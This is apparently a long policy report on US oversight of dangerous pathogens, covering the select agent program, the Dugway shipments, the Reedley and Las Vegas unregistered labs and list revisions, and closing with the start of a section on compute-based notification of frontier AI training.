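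Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an independent government agency, has overseen work with pathogens since a smallpox outbreak in 1978. It owns none of the laboratories it inspects and controls its own budget and staffing. After foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory in 2007, the government also made it responsible for inspecting work with animal pathogens, a job previously done by the environment and farming department. By July 2017 it oversaw 434 high-containment laboratories. Its inspectors concentrate on the laboratories where an accident would do the most damage, and they do not count vials at every visit. A separate counter-terrorism office handles security for the most dangerous pathogens.

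The program's officials defended its position inside the CDC and APHIS. Inspectors can consult scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and the program can draw on its parent agencies for money and administrative help. CDC officials said that being part of an emergency response office had let them react quickly to the Dugway shipments. The CDC had also moved the program in 2003 to a part of the agency that had no registered laboratories, so its director did not answer to the managers of the laboratories it inspected. Canada and Switzerland also keep the regulator in the same department as some of the laboratories it oversees.

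A separate American agency could keep some of these advantages. It could get scientific advice from outside committees, as Britain's regulator does. Access to emergency funds and staff would be harder to replace, especially for a program with a combined budget of about $26.5 million in 2016. A new agency would also take time to build.

The Dugway shipments are weak evidence for a separate regulator. Dugway belonged to the Army, while the CDC, which led the investigation, is in a different department and had no stake in Dugway's reputation. The program was already independent of Dugway in GAO's sense, but it still missed the shipments because the rules let the laboratory judge whether its samples were dead. A new agency with the same exclusion for dead samples would presumably have missed them too. The CDC's own incidents in 2014 are better evidence, since a separate regulator would not have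 needed to borrow CDC inspectors or justify its leniency towards a partner.

The penalty figures also don't clearly show that the program was lenient with federal laboratories. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. Federal laboratories made up 13% of registered entities in 2024, and if the share was similar in those years, one in ten is roughly proportionate. No federal laboratory had paid a fine by 2017. The law allows such fines, but the health department's inspector general had decided against imposing them because the money would only move from one part of the government to another, a problem that a separate regulator would also face.

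GAO did not recommend a new regulator. Since 2009 it had called for a single body to assess how many high-containment laboratories the country needs, what risks they pose together and how the government should oversee them. In 2017 it asked the program to assess the risks of its existing structure and address any it found. Both departments accepted all 11 of the report's recommendations, although CDC officials said their own review of risks had not identified independence as a key concern.

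### The 2017 rule

The departments changed the exclusion in January 2017. Under the new rule, described in the Federal Register, a laboratory can keep using an inactivated select agent outside the regulations only if it killed the agent by a "validated inactivation procedure", meaning that it has test data showing the procedure works. The laboratory must also keep written records for three years and review its procedures every year and after any failure or change of lead scientist.

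Many laboratories had objected that the government was reacting to a false public impression created by mistakes at federal sites. The health department disagreed, saying past inactivation had "proved to be inadequate". But it dropped a requirement for every laboratory to run one prescribed kind of test, because the test did not suit all agents and methods. It also withdrew a proposal for routine testing of representative samples, after scientists explained that this could use up material they needed. The department accepted that no laboratory can prove a sample is completely sterile and still have it available for research, so it asked for the risk to be as low as realistically possible.

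The laboratory still decides whether a procedure is valid. Inspectors verify that it has a validated procedure and may examine the data, but they do not approve each procedure in advance. The health department reasoned that not requiring advance approval would leave scientists free to develop new methods. A laboratory can still declare material exempt, but it now needs evidence that an outsider could check.

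The proposed rule would have required laboratories to report every failure to the government, which they called burdensome. Under the final rule, the Responsible Official must investigate every failure, but must report it immediately only if the cause remains unknown or the material has already moved to another location. If a recipient reported live anthrax, the official would now have to report the failure even if nobody had been exposed.

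This corrects the worst part of the old arrangement, because a laboratory now has duties towards material it has already declared exempt. It would probably have changed what happened at Dugway, where staff repeatedly found live bacteria after treatment but did not review the procedure, because each finding would have required an investigation. But if the official had attributed each failure to human error before anything left the site, Dugway would not have had to report any of them, and the program might not have noticed the pattern until an inspector read the records. Three years of records would also cover only a quarter of the period when Dugway was sending shipments.

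The department estimated that the extra paperwork would take each entity 10 to 20 hours and cost it $334 to $668 a year. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of tracing 575 shipments.

### What became of the recommendations

GAO has closed every recommendation from both reports as implemented. In November 2017 the program added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form, so officials can now find such incidents without reading every description. According to GAO's record of the 2016 recommendations, the program also adopted written enforcement criteria, and the 2020 edition of the main laboratory safety manual included advice on tracking shipments of inactivated material.

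The program also changed its structure. A procedure from December 2017 again requires APHIS to lead inspections of CDC laboratories and the CDC to lead inspections of APHIS laboratories, and officials now check before and after each visit that the correct agency leads. An outside review of the program's independence, finished in March 2019, produced eight further recommendations. Inspectors now set their priorities using scores for each entity's size, agents and past compliance, according to GAO's record of the 2017 recommendations. The Defense Department separately accepted four recommendations in GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, including one to ensure the independence of its own oversight.

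A closed recommendation means that an agency took the step GAO asked for, or something close to it, not that fewer live samples leave laboratories. The program's 2024 annual report does not give the number of releases that came from failed inactivation, so the public cannot tell whether the rule has worked.

GAO could also be generous in closing recommendations. It had asked the departments to coordinate research on inactivation, and it closed that recommendation in 2020 after a working group drafted a road map and consulted experts. Three years later, Haines and Gronvall found that the country still had no applied biosafety research program. They thought such a program might have prevented the CDC's anthrax incident. They also examined 33 recommendations that two federal committees had made after the 2014 accidents, and judged that the government had ignored six and only partly carried out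 another 11.

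## The unregistered laboratories in Reedley and Las Vegas

Inspectors could at least visit Dugway and the CDC's Atlanta laboratories and read their records. In December 2022 a city employee in Reedley, a farming town in California, came across a laboratory that had never registered. In early 2026 police and federal agents searched two houses in Las Vegas linked to the same man as the Reedley laboratory. Nobody found either place through a register, and it is still unclear whether either held anything that the select agent rules cover.

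### A garden hose in Reedley

Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been vacant for more than a decade. Inside, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a November 2023 report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, she found three women in lab coats who appeared to be packing goods for shipment. The building also held medical-grade freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 white mice.

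Harper told Fresno County and the FBI. Local officials say the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Officials returned with a warrant on 16 March 2023 and found about 30 refrigerators and freezers. Some vials were labeled with the names of pathogens in English or Mandarin, some with a code, and many had no label. A worker described the mice as genetically engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19 virus.

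Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, was a Chinese citizen using the name David He. He was wanted in Canada, where he faced a C$330 million judgment for stealing American intellectual property. His companies, Universal Meditech and later Prestige Biotech, sold test kits for pregnancy, COVID-19 and drugs. Zhu asked the city not to destroy the samples and to let him move them using a firm that had no licence to transport pathogens, but the city refused.

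CDC staff inspected the warehouse from 2 to 4 May, after months of requests from local officials and a call from Reedley's member of Congress. Relying entirely on labels, they listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents. The list included HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium and the deadliest form of malaria, but also *Nostoc*, a pond and soil bacterium that does not normally infect people. The inspectors thought the tuberculosis and COVID-19 samples looked like specimens taken for diagnosis rather than cultures.

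The CDC's conclusion that there was "no evidence of select agents or toxins" meant only that its staff had not seen a label naming one. They did not test the coded or unlabeled vials, and nobody ever found the full key to the code. When Fresno County offered to pay for packing and shipping samples to a suitable laboratory, CDC officials replied that they did not "see an urgent need to test samples at the moment". They reasoned that most of what they could identify fell outside their authority and did not seriously threaten public health.

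In July contractors began to destroy the contents under a court order. Local officials say they then found a freezer labelled "Ebola" that held sealed silver bags. They emailed the CDC on the afternoon of 6 July, but by the time a CDC official replied the next morning, they had already destroyed the bags. The official did not recall seeing the label and said the CDC would normally look for the name on the vial. Nobody could produce a photograph of the label, but the committee obtained written statements about it.

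Some later accounts, such as ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), credit the CDC with discovering this freezer, but the CDC's own report does not mention it. One word on a freezer door is weak evidence that the freezer held Ebola, a Tier 1 agent that very few laboratories in the world can handle, but nobody could rule it out after the bags were gone.

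### The CDC's reasons for not testing

Local officials pressed the CDC again in September 2023. By their account, a CDC official told them the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. Nicole Zieba, Reedley's city manager, asked whether the CDC could stop a terrorist who had taken the label off a vial of a deadly virus. The official replied that the CDC had no authority to test that vial, and that this was a known gap.

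The House Select Committee on the CCP thought the official was wrong. It found no law against testing unlabelled samples, and it noted that the CDC had tested unlabelled samples of suspected anthrax spores after the 2001 anthrax letters. The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. The South China Morning Post reported that the agency had cited protocol.

The committee has the stronger legal argument. If the government could test only material that the holder had labelled as a select agent, anyone could avoid the rules by leaving the label blank. Similarly, Dugway's anthrax was handled outside the rules because the laboratory had declared it dead.

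A lack of legal power also cannot fully explain this, since the CDC had treated testing as unnecessary rather than forbidden in its earlier email. The committee found no sign that the CDC had offered to connect Reedley with another federal laboratory, such as the biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

### The houses in Las Vegas

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. In January 2026 the FBI's Las Vegas office alerted the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), a joint center of local, state and federal agencies, to two houses connected with people from the Reedley case. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) traces the discovery to several visitors who said they had become "deathly ill" after being in one of the houses.

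Investigators searched both houses on 31 January and 1 February. SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of briefing slides, reports that someone had brought the material from California to try to open a laboratory in Las Vegas, and had moved items from one address to another in late 2023. A property manager was renting out the houses short-term.

The FBI recovered 1,266 samples and sent them to a laboratory, which tested 15. The only pathogens the slides name in connection with those tests are influenza A and B, and ordinary human influenza is not a select agent. In March the FBI said that poor storage had badly degraded many of the materials, which limited its ability to identify them. Las Vegas police have since asked for the samples back and plan to have more of them tested. A negative result would be only weak evidence that a vial had been harmless, because tests may not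 detect a pathogen in a degraded sample.

No published test explains why the visitors fell ill. Howell writes that Zhu was apparently able to keep the Las Vegas laboratory running from federal custody. The slides support the weaker claim that his associates stored material there and had at some point tried to open a laboratory. The samples had been left to degrade in a rented house, which suggests storage more than research.

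After a two-week trial in May 2026, a jury convicted Zhu of conspiracy, of selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the convictions concerned the biological material, which surprised Zieba, according to ABC30. The defence asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that the court would consider the motion on 16 November and had scheduled sentencing on the 12 counts for 14 December. State health officials were still clearing test kits from the warehouse on 9 November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

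The most serious allegation, that Zhu was working for the Chinese government, remains unproven. The House committee documented his leadership of state-linked companies in China and more than $1.3 million in unexplained transfers from Chinese banks. It also judged that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not fit a bioweapons program. Howell objects that a hostile state could use less lethal agents against particular people, but accepts that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal.

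Fraud is the simpler explanation, and the jury's verdict supports it, but it doesn't explain all the evidence. The committee found that Zhu's companies were relabelling imported kits as American-made, which doesn't require mice or frozen pathogens. Brochures from the early 2010s advertised tests for malaria and hepatitis B and C, which might account for a few of the samples.

### Why no register listed the warehouse

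None of the 20 agents the CDC named is on the human or overlap lists in the eCFR. Those lists include the original SARS virus and deliberately made hybrids of it with the COVID-19 virus, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. If the labels were accurate and complete, an honest company could have kept the whole collection without telling the Federal Select Agent Program. Better enforcement of the select agent rules would not have revealed the warehouse.

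Other rules did apply, or might have applied to a different sort of laboratory.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Why it did not reveal Reedley |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent registration | Anyone who holds a listed agent | No label that the CDC read named a listed agent |
| Federal policies on risky research | Mostly laboratories with federal funding | The warehouse belonged to a private business |
| CDC import permits | Anyone who brings infectious material into the country | The CDC found no import records on site to check |
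| California's registration of medical-waste producers | Businesses that produce medical waste | The companies did not register |

The gap in the second row is large. About a quarter of American pathogen research takes place in the private sector, according to Howell. The House committee quotes a GAO finding from January 2023 that the government does not oversee privately funded research unless it involves select agents, even if the work could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The main federal safety guidelines for laboratories are not law.

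The pathogen sales were another missed opportunity. The committee found that Zhu's companies had bought pathogens from accredited American laboratories. No federal requirement comparable to the select agent transfer rules covers buyers of unlisted pathogens. By contrast, the committee pointed out, a pharmacy must check photo identification and record the sale before handing over cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine.

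Leaving most pathogens off the list is defensible, because the program exists to control agents that could cause a catastrophe, and HIV would make a poor weapon of mass destruction. Unlisted agents can still do a lot of harm. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious group in Oregon sickened more than 700 people by contaminating salad bars with *Salmonella*, which is not on the human or overlap lists today. They had bought the bacteria from an American laboratory.

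Nobody keeps a complete list of the country's high-containment laboratories, which are built for dangerous pathogens. The select agent program has records only of those that hold select agents. The committee concluded that nobody can say how many other hidden laboratories exist, because no system monitors them. Although a full list would be useful for planning and inspection, it would not have included the Reedley warehouse, which had a safety cabinet but nothing close to high containment.

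### Forgotten vials and Form 6

Most people who hold a select agent without registration are probably not hiding it. Entities have reported discovering a select agent they were not registered to possess at least 100 times since 2003, according to a proposed rule that the CDC published in the Federal Register on 30 January 2024. Many of the samples came from studies by scientists who had since left, and nobody had taken over responsibility for the samples. Some were labeled with obsolete pathogen names, and others were in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

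The best-known example of such a discovery is the smallpox vials found at the National Institutes of Health in 2014. The program already inspected that institution, so the 100 reports need not all come from places unknown to it. The reports average about five a year and exclude vials that nobody has found or that someone found and destroyed without reporting.

The proposed rule would define a discovery as the finding of a select agent by someone who did not know it was there. Anyone who possessed an agent not covered by an exemption or certificate would have to report it immediately on a new form, APHIS/CDC Form 6. In December 2024, however, the CDC finalized only the proposed changes to the list of agents and left the rest to a second rule, according to the Federal Register. In August 2026, the eCFR still did not include the new definition, and its section on the regulation's scope did not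 include the proposed wording on discoveries.

The CDC has proceeded with the form, Form 6, separately. On 8 September 2026 it published a Federal Register notice asking for comments by 9 November, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. Laboratories have so far reported discoveries on Form 3, which also covers losses and releases.

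A separate form should at least make discoveries easy to count. The program overlooked more than half of its reports of failed inactivation when Form 3 had no category for them, and it could easily miss discoveries in the same way. The added work looks modest, since the CDC estimates that all of the program's paperwork will take 8,919 hours a year. That is 5,416 hours more than its previous estimate, but part of the increase only corrects earlier underestimates.

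The form does less to encourage people to report. Possessing a select agent without registration can bring civil or criminal penalties, so a scientist who finds an old vial of plague has to report a violation along with the discovery. It would be easier to sterilise the vial and say nothing, and nobody else may know it existed. Scientists who remember the graduate student charged in 2002 over two vials of anthrax-infected tissue from a freezer have another reason to keep quiet.

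The proposed rule lists assessing violations as one purpose of the form, and its passage on discoveries does not offer leniency. The government would give up little by promising not to penalise anyone who promptly reports a forgotten sample. The program would need to exclude people who already knew about the sample, but the age of the vial and the employment record of the person who labelled it would often show whether someone had known.

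### The bill and the case for wider registration

Members of Congress responded to Reedley with the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act. As Howell describes it, the bill would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a federal biosafety and biosecurity team to respond when officials identify a suspicious one. A companion bill, the STOP Health Threats Act, would give local officials tools and training to recognise unsafe laboratories. Congress had passed neither bill when Howell wrote in March 2026, and either will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

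The federal team would address what went wrong after Harper's visit, when a small city spent months looking for help. But if the team may act only on high-containment laboratories, officials could argue that a warehouse with failing freezers is not one, and the team would have no role in the case that inspired the bill. The companion bill seems to better fit how the laboratories were discovered, because a local official found the one in Reedley and illness among visitors led to the discovery of the Las Vegas houses.

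Howell wants to go further, with federal oversight of privately funded research and with identification and reporting requirements for buying dangerous pathogens that are not on the select agent list. Canada already requires a licence for many such pathogens. A laboratory there with a collection like Reedley's, which the CDC placed in risk groups 2 and 3, would probably need one.

One objection is that Zhu would not have applied, since he used a false name and his companies ignored a California registration requirement that already covered them. A register mostly lists people who are willing to be on it, so a government would have the same difficulty using one to find unreported AI training.

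This objection is strong but incomplete, because a duty to register also makes unregistered possession an offence. If federal law had required a licence for tuberculosis bacteria, the label on one vial would have given the CDC or the FBI a reason to seize the collection and test it. SNCTC's slides list the lack of "clear authority to regulate or investigate" among the lessons of the Las Vegas case. Registration would also help firefighters, at least with the laboratories that complied. Reedley's fire department estimated that a fire among the warehouse's chemicals would have forced it to evacuate at least a city block, including the police department and city hall.

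The number of laboratories is a more serious problem. The CDC's list for Reedley included *E. coli* and *Streptococcus*, which hospital laboratories grow every day. The select agent program oversees only 230 registered entities and already takes years to process some applications. If thousands of hospitals and small companies had to register too, inspectors would have less time for laboratories that hold anthrax or plague. Requiring only a notification, with an address, a contact and the types of pathogen held, would be much less work than licensing and would still make concealment an offence. Hospitals could probably comply, since unregistered ones already file release reports.

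Checks by suppliers have a different advantage, because they do not rely only on the buyer's honesty. A culture collection that had to verify its customers might have noticed that Universal Meditech was what the committee called "little more than a corporate filing and a website". But a determined buyer could use a more convincing front company, and a culture collection would not have handled samples that came from patients, as the CDC thought the tuberculosis and COVID-19 samples did.

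The cheapest reform would be for Congress to require a named federal laboratory to test suspicious biological samples when state or local officials ask, which would not require a register. Reedley's officials had access to the vials and had offered to pay for testing, so under such a rule they would probably have learned, before anyone destroyed the evidence, whether the warehouse held a select agent.

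## Research on listed pathogens and the removal of Brucella from the list

The CDC did not test the Reedley samples, partly because none of the labels its staff had read named a pathogen on the select agent list. Every duty in the program depends on that list, from the FBI check to the report of a needlestick. Listing organisms that would make poor weapons forces scientists to spend time and money on precautions that do little to prevent an attack. Anyone may keep a dangerous organism without telling the program if the list omits it.

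### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus published before the two laws with those published after. They looked at how many papers appeared, who wrote them, which institutions worked together and how much US research funding the work received. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Anything that made all microbiology more expensive should also have affected the *Klebsiella* figures.

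Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding. The last column follows from those numbers.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Anthrax papers cost about $59,000 each before the laws and about $333,000 each after them. Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research, but papers on *Klebsiella*, which is not a select agent, also became more expensive. If we divide by the *Klebsiella* increase, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

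Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. After the anthrax letters, the government released "unprecedented billions" for bioterrorism research, according to Miller in *Bioterrorism Research*. Research on *Klebsiella* presumably received no such increase. A sudden rise in funding temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar under any rules, because new laboratories need buildings and staff before they can publish.

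Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research funded. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work on bacteria in a dish. He also notes that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, so the comparison already allows for some of it. His point about animal experiments is a good one, although he is not a neutral critic because he worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the framework for the 1996 law.

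The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, so the gap between them also suggests that something besides the rules had an effect. Anthrax may have attracted more of the new money because someone had just used it in an attack. Ebola laboratories may also have had less to change, since they already worked at maximum containment.

Some predicted harms did not appear. After 2002, more papers came out, and more organisations took part and collaborated. Research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) also reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that the Army collaborated much more than before. But authors left the field faster than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who moved on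 after their degrees.

The rules and the money arrived together, so their effects on this growth are hard to separate. Supporters of the rules can cite the growth as evidence that the rules did little damage, but the field might have grown even more with lighter rules. The cost figures have the same weakness.

The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said the laws had inhibited such collaboration. In the published results, joint papers with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that did not involve holding live, virulent bacteria. Most anthrax research of that kind falls outside the select agent rules, so controls on possession are unlikely to have directly caused the decline.

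Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter a maximum-containment laboratory. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-level training laboratory. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier. Some of these delays came from the Army's own rules and from similar laws abroad. Casman thought it would help to cut paperwork such as the requirement to record exact volumes when someone moves a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

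### Compliance costs, lost collections and withdrawals

In December 2002 the government expected the new rule to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 the following year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. The government counted 1,653 laboratories that held listed agents, although some safety experts had expected the rule to affect only 200 to 250.

Later official estimates are hard to compare because they cover different costs. In 2021 the CDC adjusted a 2005 figure for inflation and put the first-year cost for a medium-sized research institute registering for the first time at about $79,000, with a range from $41,000 to $937,000. In 2024 it estimated a one-time cost of $29,069, which covers only the labour of applying, at 12 hours a week for eight months, and not equipment such as locks and alarms.

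An institution that is already registered pays far less to add another agent than a newcomer pays to register. In 2021, the CDC estimated the cost of adding an agent at about $67, for an hour's work on a form. Newcomers may therefore choose an unlisted organism instead.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for compulsory security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers nevertheless agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. That survey presumably missed people who had already left the field because of the rules.

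Some of the damage may be permanent. Casadevall and Relman, two scientists who criticised the rules, suggested that curators had destroyed many collections of microbes rather than register them. The program tried to place unwanted collections elsewhere, according to Morse, but nobody knows how many were lost. Some might have been lost anyway because their owners lacked steady funding for them.

The program has also shrunk. More than 13,000 people were approved for access at the end of 2012, and that number had fallen by about a third by the end of 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's figures do not include the reasons for the decline. The 105 entities that withdrew from 2015 to 2024 may have finished their projects, lost their funding or found the rules too burdensome.

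### How the government decides what to list

The 2002 act requires the health department to consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work against it. The department may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. According to the Federal Register (2024), the CDC also considers how well an agent survives in the air, how easily someone could produce or modify it, and how much cleanup a release would require. For animal and plant diseases, economic damage and effects on trade matter most.

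The original 1997 list had 42 entries, drawn from a list that a group of countries used to control exports. According to *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025), it had 79 entries in 2008, partly because the 2002 legislation had added agricultural diseases. A presidential order in 2010 led to cuts, and by March 2025 the list had 63 entries.

The law requires a review of the list at least every two years. A committee of federal scientists advises the CDC, which also invites public comments. The agriculture department has looked for a more systematic method. *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework*, published in 2023, compared two ways of scoring animal pathogens, and the one that combined 21 criteria more closely reproduced the existing list. Scoring could make decisions more consistent, but agreement with the existing list is weak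 evidence for a method if that list is out of date.

Exclusions allow smaller adjustments. For a weakened SARS hybrid, for example, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* asks for a record of not causing disease in people or relevant animals, and for the genetic changes that weaken it. An exclusion helps only if the laboratory can identify what it has. The milder type of monkeypox virus has been excluded since 2012, but during the 2022 outbreak common tests could not distinguish it from the more dangerous type. The program therefore treated any sample of unknown type as a select agent.

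### The SARS hybrids of 2021

In November 2021 the CDC added to the select agent list hybrids that combine the COVID-19 virus with genes that make the original SARS virus more harmful. It feared that someone could produce a virus that spread like COVID-19 and caused disease as severe as SARS.

The CDC skipped the usual public comment period because no federal regulation covered these experiments, according to the Federal Register notice. The rule took effect the day it was published. Anyone who had such a virus had 30 days to notify the program and 90 days to register. Scientists now need approval before they make one.

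By May 2022 nobody had asked to add the hybrids to a registration, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Interim Final Rule (IFR)* (2022). Perhaps nobody was working on them, or perhaps the rule had discouraged people who were considering it. The CDC finalized the hybrids' addition to the list in March 2023.

Most entries on the list name an organism, but this one describes something a scientist might make, so it can cover viruses that do not exist yet. Its boundary is less certain because the CDC did not give a complete list of the SARS genes that count, and asked the public to suggest others that could make the COVID-19 virus more harmful.

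### Nearly five years to remove Brucella

On 17 March 2020 the CDC asked for comments on whether to remove from the list three species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that had infected the worker at Texas A&M. Of 335 comments, 325 favoured removing at least one species and two favoured keeping them. The advisory committee held seven meetings on the comments, the last in December 2020. The CDC published its formal proposal on 30 January 2024 and the final rule on 17 December, and the change took effect on 16 January 2025.

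The formal stage, from proposal to final rule, took less than 11 months. Most of the delay came in the three years between the committee's last meeting and the proposal. The CDC gave no reason for that gap, though the pandemic probably contributed.

*Brucella* was removed from the list because brucellosis kills few people, rarely spreads from person to person and responds to antibiotics, all of which was already known. To support its view that *Brucella* was an unlikely weapon, the CDC quoted a 2006 article that described the bacterium's place among bioterrorism agents as mainly historical.

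Livestock groups hoped that removal would lead to better tests, because existing tests sometimes wrongly identify healthy animals as infected. Researchers wanted to study vaccines for wildlife. According to *Brucellosis Surveillance*, the CDC also expects to receive more specimens from patients, which should help it track the disease.

The savings for existing laboratories are small. In July 2024, 112 of the 236 registered entities had *Brucella* on their certificates, but only three had no other select agent. The other 109 must still follow the rules for their other select agents, and the CDC expected no change in their costs. Newcomers who want to study only *Brucella* benefit more, since they no longer have to register.

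Removal also ends laboratories' duty to report *Brucella* accidents to the program. If a worker caught *Brucella* at Texas A&M today, the university would not have to file a release report. Health authorities still collect reports of brucellosis cases, but an exposure that made nobody ill could go unrecorded. The CDC expects laboratories to keep following the national safety manual, which is guidance rather than law. Because *Brucella* accidents no longer count, the number of releases reported for 2025 will probably fall even if laboratories are no safer.

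The same rules package removed African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. It also raised Nipah virus to Tier 1, although nine of the ten commenters on that change opposed it. All eight entities registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent, so the CDC expected the change to add almost no cost.

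It makes sense to add a dangerous virus faster than to remove a milder one, because a mistake about the dangerous virus could kill many more people. But Wells and colleagues argue that the program has become a "regulatory one-way street". They found no published criteria for removing an agent, and they think the rules discourage the research on vaccines and treatments that could justify removal. They want the government to set thresholds in advance. The endangered species list is similar in that it uses the same criteria to add and remove species.

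The removal of *Brucella* shows that agents can leave the list, and Wells and colleagues credit the 2024 review with explaining its criteria more clearly. Their criticism applies better to Tier 1, which has gained two agents since 2012 and lost none. In 2024 the CDC concluded that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them in Tier 1 because separate rules for the bacteria and their toxin would have confused laboratories and inspectors. A legal threshold for AI training compute could also outlast the reasons for it unless someone has a duty to revise it.

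### Names, sequences and functions

A list of names can also miss new or altered organisms. One commenter on the 2024 rule said a list no longer suited a world of engineered and unknown pathogens. The CDC replied that the law requires it to keep a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review.

In 2006 a federal advisory board asked whether regulators could define select agents by the properties their genes encode. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) answered by distinguishing classification from prediction. Classification means comparing a new genetic sequence with known ones to decide, for example, whether it belongs with Ebola. Prediction means working out from an unfamiliar sequence whether the organism would be dangerous. The committee thought that existing technology could support classification but not reliable prediction.

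Its explanation started with the easiest problem, predicting what a single protein does. A group of proteins that work together is harder, and a whole organism in controlled conditions is harder still. Disease is among the hardest cases because it depends on how a pathogen, its host and their surroundings interact. A criminal law also needs a definite answer about whether someone's sample is covered, but a prediction would give only a probability.

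Advances in biology would not be enough to determine select agent status from a genome, because that status also depends on other facts, such as whether a vaccine is available and how the public would react to an attack. The committee thought that reliable prediction might be decades away, or more than a century. It also opposed a special research effort to develop such prediction, because a tool that recognised dangerous sequences could help someone design them.

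Classification would require deciding, for each agent, how many of its genetic parts must be present and how closely each must match the known version. A company that makes DNA to order could then check whether an order was for a select agent. The committee also described a "yellow flag" system, a database of worrying sequences that would prompt a review without making possession illegal. It did not recommend adopting either system, because it had not weighed the costs.

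The committee considered hybrids of different organisms outside the scope of the select agent rules, but eleven years later the CDC listed the SARS hybrids.

By 2026 the technology had changed more than the law. The National Research Council knew of only a few modest successes in designing a single protein from scratch, but such design has since become common. This progress is on the easiest part of the prediction problem and does not by itself enable a regulator to predict how an unfamiliar virus would behave in people. The CDC acknowledged in 2024 that creating dangerous agents synthetically was becoming easier and said it would review the risk further.

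The rules cover infectious genetic material from listed viruses and synthetic genes for the toxic forms of listed toxins. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal analysis, criticises the rules' focus on whole genomes, which leaves out shorter sequences that could help someone build a dangerous organism.

Federal research policy has moved further towards regulating experiments by what they do. In July 2026 the government acted against "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The term usually refers to experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, so such a policy can apply to unlisted organisms.

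The new policy's limits are harder to judge than those of the select agent list. Even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A scientist can usually check a name against the select agent list in minutes, which is an advantage when a mistake could lead to prosecution. The list also applies to privately funded laboratories, whereas the new policy is aimed at federally funded research.

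## Advance notification of frontier AI training

AI law has no equivalent of the select agent list. Nobody can list a dangerous model before a company has trained it, and it is hard to predict from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do. Legislators have therefore mostly tied notification duties to training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

### Estimating training compute

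For a large language model, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

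Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters that the company trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

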